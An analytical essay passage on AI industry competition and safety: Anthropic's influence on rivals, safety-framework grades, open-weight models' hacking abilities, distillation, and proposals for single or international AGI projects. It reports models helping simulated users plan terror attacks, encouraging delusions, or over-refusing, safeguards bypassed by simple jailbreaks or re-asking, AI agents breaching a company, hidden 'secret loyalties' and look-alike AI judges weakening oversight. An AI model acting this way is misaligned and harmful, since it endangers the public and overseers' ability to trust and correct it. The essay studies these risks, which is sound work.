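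This is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he does not name the practices or the companies that copied them. Anthropic also has other attractions, including money. At the price of its November 2026 stock market listing, its 5,300 employees held stakes worth more than $40 million on average. A researcher might value both safety and money, and the reason they give a rejected employer will not show which mattered more.

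In his December 2026 reply to Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that applicants may cite safety because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would make the company they turned down overestimate how much recruits care about safety. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A company that makes this mistake will try harder to satisfy researchers' safety concerns.

Movement between companies also has a drawback. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they believed it was not taking safety seriously enough, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. When such people leave, the company loses some of the staff most likely to object to a rushed release. If the most worried researchers gather at the most careful company, the safety gap between developers may widen. Large shareholdings could also make employees less willing to support a delay that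 would lower the stock price.

### From one framework to about a dozen

Frontier safety frameworks are the best example of one company's practice becoming a general standard. Only Anthropic had one in September 2023, and about a dozen companies have now published one. This fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, in which one company shows that a practice is feasible and its rivals then find it harder to explain why they have not adopted it.

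Governments also pushed companies to write these documents. Leading developers pledged to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute connects the latest updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic's example may have shown governments what to ask for, in which case it still deserves some credit. But public pressure and law also led to some of the changes attributed to competition.

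A developer can also have a framework without being safe. The institute's Summer 2026 index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. They chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. "Existential safety" in the table means preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

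| Developer | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Overall grade, Winter 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
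| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F |

The three developers with the most capable models have the three best grades, so competition has not driven the relatively careful companies out of the lead. But their success does not seem to have led the others to improve. Of the eight developers that also appeared in the previous index, only Meta improved, while four got worse. The period is short, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so part of the decline may come from the change in method.

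The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The four companies that did not answer the survey took the last four places, and the institute admits that it can be hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. The institute could not assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely publish it, so the expert panel lacked the same information that ordinary customers lack.

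Companies can copy a competitor's weaker safety commitments as easily as its stronger ones. The institute found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause alone if its models became too dangerous. Some cited their competitors' actions. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

A rival can also copy the form of a practice without its substance. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Other practices, such as admitting outside evaluators, are harder to copy in form only. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Anthropic said it would admit outside evaluators in September 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic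 has promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, which could make this kind of copying more regular.

### Another careful developer or another racer

Anthropic's founders had to decide whether people worried about AI should build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes their answer as a middle way between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. They would show that a careful company could succeed commercially, and so get companies to compete on safety. In his November essay, Amodei adds that Anthropic would publish its safety methods for others to use and its risk analyses for the public to judge. He argues that this could make the whole industry less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic.

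He concedes that a leading company can push its rivals harder to improve their safety practices, but that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its rivals into both, one toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one toward better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for such systems.

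Suppose again that three developers each run an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 27 percent. A more careful developer then enters with a risk of only 5 percent. If the others do not change, the total rises to about 31 percent. To keep the total from rising above 27 percent, the entrant's example must reduce each rival's risk from 10 percent to about 8.4 percent. If its arrival also speeds up the race and raises each rival's risk to 12 percent, its example must cut that risk by almost a third. These figures are invented, but in any such case the entrant must reduce its rivals' risks as well as limit its own.

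There is some evidence that Anthropic has made its rivals safer, since they adopted frameworks and promised to admit evaluators after it did. Anthropic also appears to have become a strong competitor. By September 2026, Alberto was describing a frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody knows how the other developers would have behaved if Anthropic hadn't existed. The release of ChatGPT, not anything Anthropic did, set off the product race of late 2022, and Anthropic's founders and investors might otherwise have spent the following years strengthening another developer.

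A founder's concern about safety does not reliably predict how the company will behave. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned against a race and promised to help a careful rival. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, and his AI company now has one of the worst safety grades in the industry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Mint in 2024 that without hard constraints, even companies that take safety seriously can persuade themselves to cut testing short "in order to stay in the race". A well-intentioned entrant will face the same temptation once it has a competitive position to protect.

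A company may also be able to influence rivals without leading them. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for first place. A company in close second would still attract researchers and customers, and could still publish its methods. Deliberately staying second would be difficult, because the investors and employees who give a company its influence expect it to keep improving its models. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities.

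## The least careful developer and the spread of capabilities

A race to the top can make most developers more careful and still leave the public exposed, because a single developer can release a dangerous capability. Each additional developer makes this more likely, even if competition doesn't lead anyone to cut spending on safety. If the leading companies restrict a dangerous model, the restriction works only until a less careful company builds a similar one.

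### One release is enough

Suppose that each of n developers has a probability p of releasing a dangerous capability without safeguards, and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, this comes to 14 percent for three developers, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty. It first exceeds 50 percent at 14 developers.

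Nobody has measured p for a real developer, and real decisions are not independent, because developers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all developers use a test that misses a danger one time in five. When it does, each developer has a 25 percent chance of an unsafe release, and otherwise nobody makes one. Each developer's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed 20 percent, however many developers there are. When failures happen, they involve more companies at once. But once anybody can copy a capability, a second release adds little harm, so in this example shared mistakes leave the public safer than independent ones would.

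| How developers decide | Three developers | Ten developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 5 percent each | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 percent each, but only when the shared test fails | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Independently, 1 percent each under a shared rule | 3% | 10% | 18% |

A shared rule helps much more if it covers every developer. Suppose that nine developers each have a 5 percent chance of an unsafe release and a tenth has a 30 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe release is 56 percent. A rule that lowers only the nine careful developers' chances to 1 percent reduces that overall chance to 36 percent. If the rule also lowers the tenth developer's chance to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to 10 percent.

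Differences in skill also affect the risk, because a developer that cannot build a capability cannot release it. If only four of twenty developers can build it, the risk is 19 percent instead of 64 percent. This protection shrinks as the others improve. If three developers can build something dangerous today and another learns how every two months, ten will be able to after 14 months.

Counting developers may also understate the risk, because each one can release several models a year. If every new model independently has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, three companies that each release four models have a 46 percent chance of at least one unsafe release between them that year. Twelve companies that each release one model a year would pose the same risk.

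### When everyone means well

A company can make an unsafe release without being reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper 2013, journal article 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that would affect all the others. Even if every member wants what is best for everyone, when each acts on personal judgement the action is taken more often than it should be, because the member who is most optimistic about it can go ahead alone.

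*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that publishing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that developers estimate its effect with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly conclude that publishing does good about 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

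Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people in this position from acting alone. Schubert (2022) lists practical versions, such as deliberating first, adopting a group decision procedure or deferring to the views of others. In the example, the five developers would publish the harmful model only about 1 percent of the time if they shared their estimates and followed the average, and 3 percent of the time if they took a majority vote. A developer that cannot consult its rivals can still allow for its own optimism, as a prudent bidder does. If each of the five published only when it expected a benefit of at least 0.8 units, the risk that at least one would publish the harmful model would fall back to about 16 percent, the same as for one developer.

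*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. People who ignored a consensus have exposed abuses and made important discoveries, and a strong norm of conformity might have stopped them. This objection has less force for AI models that anyone can download, because nobody can take back a model's weights after release, whereas society can abandon most bad ideas after trying them.

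AI developers also differ from the altruists in the theory in two ways that make the problem worse. They profit from a release, which gives them a reason to believe it is safe, and they hide much of the evidence they would need to share to make a good joint decision. But developers' errors tend to be similar, so adding more developers will raise the risk more slowly than in the example.

### What a restriction buys

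In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai had similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the Z.ai model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

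Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent tests of earlier open-weight models also found weak safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task and that testers got around these refusals by asking again.

Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders about five months. The benefit depends on how they used that time, because finding a flaw protects users only after the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix.

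### Measuring the gap

On general tests, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

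The 64 days are the warning defenders had between the first closed model at this level and the first one that anyone could download, while the 93 days are how old the best downloadable capability had become. The warning time varies a lot between releases. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* Most measure how well a model builds exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

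AISI ran its own tests in the summer of 2026 and put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

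The estimates differ partly because they compare different models and skills. Kimi leads the open-weight models on general tests, while GLM-5.3 led on Epoch AI's cyber index. The estimates also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, which would make a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is.

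A gap in months also depends on how fast the leaders were improving at the time. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. All these comparisons start from a closed model's release, but Raschka notes that a company may have reached the same score earlier in private.

Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a setup with 64 or more specialized chips for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points lower than the best overall. Many attackers would therefore have to rent a large model from a hosting company, which could notice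 what they were doing. But this obstacle shrinks as smaller models improve.

### A follower that held back

A follower may choose to be careful, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material on hacking from the text used in a middle stage of training and from the practice tasks on which the model later learned by trial and error, but kept the material on general programming.

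Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. The released version scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. The previous model scored 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

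This method suits open-weight models better than training a model to refuse harmful requests. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, although a skilled team could train the model on hacking material again.

Moonshot said it did not want to release "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a fairly weak standard. If the best closed models set the frontier, an open model could meet it and still be the most powerful hacking tool that anyone can download.

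Moonshot had reasons to be careful besides concern for the public. In July, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given a target and initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. China also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Moonshot must have filtered the training data before the proposal, though it may have expected such rules.

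Moonshot's restraint reduced the company's own contribution to the danger, but an attacker who found the new Kimi too weak could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Followers can narrow the gap through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and tasks and train their own model to produce similar answers. This can save a lot of research, and the follower doesn't have to copy the leader's safeguards along with its abilities.

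The US government suspects Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

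Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models in their terms of service, so a developer that uses it this way could break its contract.

It is less clear how much distillation has helped. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Several leading Chinese labs deny that it explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Everyone quoted has an interest in the answer, and similar performance does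 not show how the second developer achieved it.

If distillation matters a lot, leaders have some control over how fast their capabilities spread. They can block suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as these defenses improve and Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. One possible reason is that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to learn from. If so, refusals meant to stop criminals also slow down rivals.

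### What open weights are good for

Attackers already use open-weight models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not of a new kind. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Open weights are part of the problem, but keeping every model closed would not solve it, because attackers also use resold access.

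Low prices help both attackers and defenders. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker with many possible victims can tolerate frequent failures.

Supporters of open weights argue that many people can examine such models and repair their faults. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open AI software, accepts that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities but says this also lets people fix them, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. AISI's researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work. But most developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret, which limits scrutiny, and a corrected version does not replace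 the copies people have already downloaded.

The strongest example of defensive use comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests, as @IT recounts. It defended itself with Z.ai's open-weight GLM instead. A guardrail often cannot distinguish someone studying an attack in order to stop it from someone planning one. The reverse is also true of a model without guardrails. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*

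Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few companies. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. Cybernews reports that the financial company Revolut cut its programming costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Widely available models make it harder for one project to concentrate power.

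The companies in this debate have money at stake. After the White House threatened restrictions in July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against regulating open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. Google and OpenAI signed a day late, although both sell closed models. Anthropic's head of international business says that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", and Anthropic would lose customers to them.

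### When similar tools already exist

The argument from marginal risk is that a release does little harm if attackers can already do as much with existing models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. The added risk also depends on the kind of attack. @IT notes the argument that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves far greater practical obstacles than attacking software, so good instructions alone may add less danger for those weapons.

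Two equally capable models may still help attackers find different flaws. The security firm Echo asked Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in the same three pieces of open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that 100 of the 121 possible flaws were each reported by only one model, and that all three models agreed on just one. An attacker or defender who adds a third model might therefore find flaws that the first two missed. But Echo ran each model only once, and the same model might also report different flaws on a second run. Many of the reported flaws may not be real either, since Echo tested only some of the more serious ones.

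Small marginal risks can also add up. If each new open-weight model makes attackers 5 percent more effective than the last, no single release looks important, but after twenty releases attackers are about 2.7 times as effective as at the start. Every developer could truthfully say it had added little. The argument is most misleading when a developer counts models its rivals have not released yet. Two companies could then each justify a dangerous release by pointing to the other's plans, although neither capability would be public if both held back.

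A fair test would compare a release with what is available now and with what would be available if other developers applied the same rule. It would also count the benefits to defenders, including those who cannot get help from a closed model. Developers of closed models can make the release less necessary for these defenders by giving trusted ones fuller access. OpenAI already does this for vetted security teams through its Daybreak program, but a company under attack may need permission within hours.

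## One AI project or several

If one careless developer can undo the caution of all the others, having only one might be safer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, compares a single project with several competing ones. The US government could create a single project by merging the existing ones or closing all but the leader. Either would affect racing among Western companies, racing with China, the concentration of power and the risk of theft.

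### Racing at home and with China

A merged project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a fixed pool of resources also supports this conclusion. But Hadshar and Davidson think the improvement might be modest. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and the government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. A merger would also end any race to the top, including companies' incentive to examine each other's systems. How much a merger would improve safety depends mainly on how well regulation could restrain separate companies.

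The effect on China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson assume that a country with a large lead feels less pressure to hurry. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause once AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A single large project might also be bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas.

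Suppose the US is three months ahead of China, and pooling American computing power in a single project would bring AGI forward by six months. If bureaucracy delays the project by two months and China speeds up by five, the American lead shrinks to two months and both countries reach AGI sooner. If China speeds up by only one month, the lead grows to six. China's response would probably depend on its supply of advanced chips. Even a long lead improves safety only if the US uses it to be careful, and politicians who created the project to beat China might find it hard to order a pause.

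### Who would control the project

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any company has now. With no competitor to take its customers, it could keep its best systems for itself, and everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centers of power.

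In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. They could, for example, give an AI system "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to serve its developers or a few other people. Such loyalties would be harder to discover if no rival company employed experts who could recognize them and had a reason to expose them. Competition offers only partial protection, because a company in a hurry has an excuse to skip internal checks.

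The government could limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, requiring the project to publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby politicians. But without competitors, the project wouldn't have to sell good products to survive. It would do so only because a rule required it, and a sufficiently powerful project might get the rule changed or ignore it. The case for merging therefore depends on finding limits that would still work once the project was powerful, and Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan for this.

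### Protection against theft

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and with more effort. Merging projects would probably do more to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive.

Suppose a hostile state has a 50 percent chance of stealing the merged project's model. If the state needs only one model and its attempts are independent, three separate companies would be equally safe only if each had about a 21 percent chance of losing its model. Each would have to be much better protected than the merged project or attract much weaker attacks.

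Hadshar and Davidson expected the government to be willing and able to secure several companies or make them secure themselves. That looks less certain two years later, since the leading companies still can't stop the most capable state hackers.

### A tentative answer

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very unsure, and would reconsider if regulation could not restrain racing or if only a single project could be made secure. Their answer also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely could accept most of their analysis and still favor a merger.

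They also reject the argument that a merger is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one project. If building AGI costs each company 100 units and the market for it is worth 250, two companies can split the market and each make a profit, but three would lose money. Rising costs may therefore reduce the number of developers without leaving only one. A government that wants influence over AI can also get it through contracts.

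Hadshar and Davidson think that how well AI projects are run matters more than how many there are. They would rather improve both arrangements, a single project and several, than campaign for a merger that could turn out well or badly.

### Fewer gambles

Supporters of a single project compare building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which a few are deadly. Each new system might escape human control, and if destroying is easier than protecting, a safe system built three months earlier might not be able to stop it. It would then be best to draw rarely and improve the odds between draws, but more projects would mean more draws, as with unsafe releases.

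But a merger does not necessarily reduce the number of models trained, since a project with three companies' computers could train as many as the three companies did separately. The benefit would come from making a single decision about when to stop, and from applying the lessons of each attempt before the next.

Several projects could also be safer than one, because one success could protect everyone. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 40 percent chance of finding a reliable way to control AGI. If they share whatever they discover, there is a 78 percent chance that all three will have a reliable method. If each keeps its discovery secret, the chance is only 6 percent. A merged project with the same 40 percent chance would fall in between, although its larger staff might improve its odds. So the comparison depends heavily on whether rivals would share what they found. Companies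 publish safety research, but may want to keep a method secret if it also makes their products better.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes how a single project could use its freedom from competition. The project would first gather evidence about how difficult alignment is, then set measures of progress and forecast whether it would solve alignment before smarter-than-human AI arrived. If it was not on track, it could halt. The forecast has to come early because people could not learn from a failure that permanently cost them control. Competing companies could make the same kind of forecast, but each would have more reason to ignore a bad one if its rivals were going to continue anyway.

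### Sharing control among countries

A national project would need the power to stop other developers as well as the ability to build AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that it would probably have to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones. The paper leaves open whether the government should run one enormous project or oversee several, and whether other countries should take part.

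Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a detailed plan for a multilateral version, modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to switches to shut down the data centers.

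The US would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty gives the other eight founding members a combined 15 percent of the shares. If every share carried a vote, the nine founding members would together have 67 percent of the votes, just enough for a major decision.

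The plan is meant to give the project at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down for months at a time when AI is improving fastest. But the draft does not list a pause in training as a major decision, so the US could probably block one with its ordinary majority. The other members would have some influence through the shutdown switches and through a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes. Forethought tentatively supports the plan but has become more hesitant, partly because commercial incentives might be enough to get alignment solved.

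This proposal might not conflict with Hadshar and Davidson's worry about power if AI began to improve extremely quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could then become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Having had several competitors would be no protection, and what would matter is who controlled the winner. A coalition of democracies would be harder for one leader to capture than a company or a single government. Forethought recommends a temporary arrangement, because people could design better permanent rules after more thought and with AI's help. It makes this case only for a very fast takeoff. If rivals stay within a few months of each other and none can use its lead to shut out the rest, the case for keeping several projects is stronger.

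*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a unified global project as a way to end a race in which developers want to slow down but fear being overtaken. Members could decide together how to divide resources between capability and safety, while other developers remained under restrictions. The project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become more powerful than any single member state.

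A more limited option is a central body that handles only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Hadshar and Davidson suggest it could share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. No Western company could then race to pre-train a larger model, but customers would still have a choice of products. The body would have to be kept from using its best model for its own advantage, and companies could still race in later stages of training, which can add dangerous skills such as hacking.

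### What two rivals found in each other's models

One argument for keeping several developers is that they can check one another. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the models' usual filters for the tests, so the results reflect the models themselves more than the products people used.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An agent based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude also scored the results. When given instructions that encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with requests such as planning terrorist attacks or shopping for nuclear materials. Usually a direct request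 was enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were both especially likely to encourage simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safety training. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. A developer that tested only its own models would have seen one side of this trade-off and might have thought it unavoidable.

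The exercise uncovered no disaster that either company had missed. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. OpenAI learned more from unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report serious wrongdoing to outsiders. One flaw in Anthropic's tests was that it had built the software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 percent of the conversations.

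Either company could have declined to take part, and the tests could not have stopped a release because all the models were already public. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of their work because of the effort involved, and considered it more practical to publish tests for anyone to use. An independent organization could run those tests on a single developer's models, but it would have no rival's models to compare them with.

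### Shared blind spots

Developers can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. A model that checked another by comparing answers would therefore miss most of the errors on questions both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

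In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of this correlation could reflect events that would have surprised any forecaster. But the study also suggests that the models make similar errors partly because companies train them on much of the same internet text, use similar basic architectures and reward answers that human raters find helpful.

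This last practice could give rivals the same safety problem. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, every company that trains on their ratings may produce a model that flatters its users. If the companies also use similar models to judge the results, they may not notice. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Anthropic usually hid the tested model's identity from Claude, but that would not remove any preference Claude has for answers like its own.

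Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better measure of independence than the number of companies. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then measured how well two models' answers compressed together, since answers that share patterns compress better. After correcting for simpler similarities, such as how often the same characters appeared, they compared the models' mistakes on ten other sets of questions. After allowing for chance, the most distinct pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar ones.

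These were mistakes on test questions, so dangerous behavior may follow a different pattern. Still, two developers with very different training methods might check each other better than five with similar ones. Distillation could weaken these checks, because a company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model may also copy the rival model's blind spots.

### When every system obeys its owner

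Several developers might all build AI that does what its owners ask and still end up with a result that nobody wants. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a future in which companies hand their management to AI because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than people can follow. Their products are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

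It makes little difference in this story which company automates first or whether AI replaces managers before engineers. Competition rewards whoever takes the next step, so if one company stops, others continue. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding new ways to cooperate, in addition to giving individual AI systems better goals.

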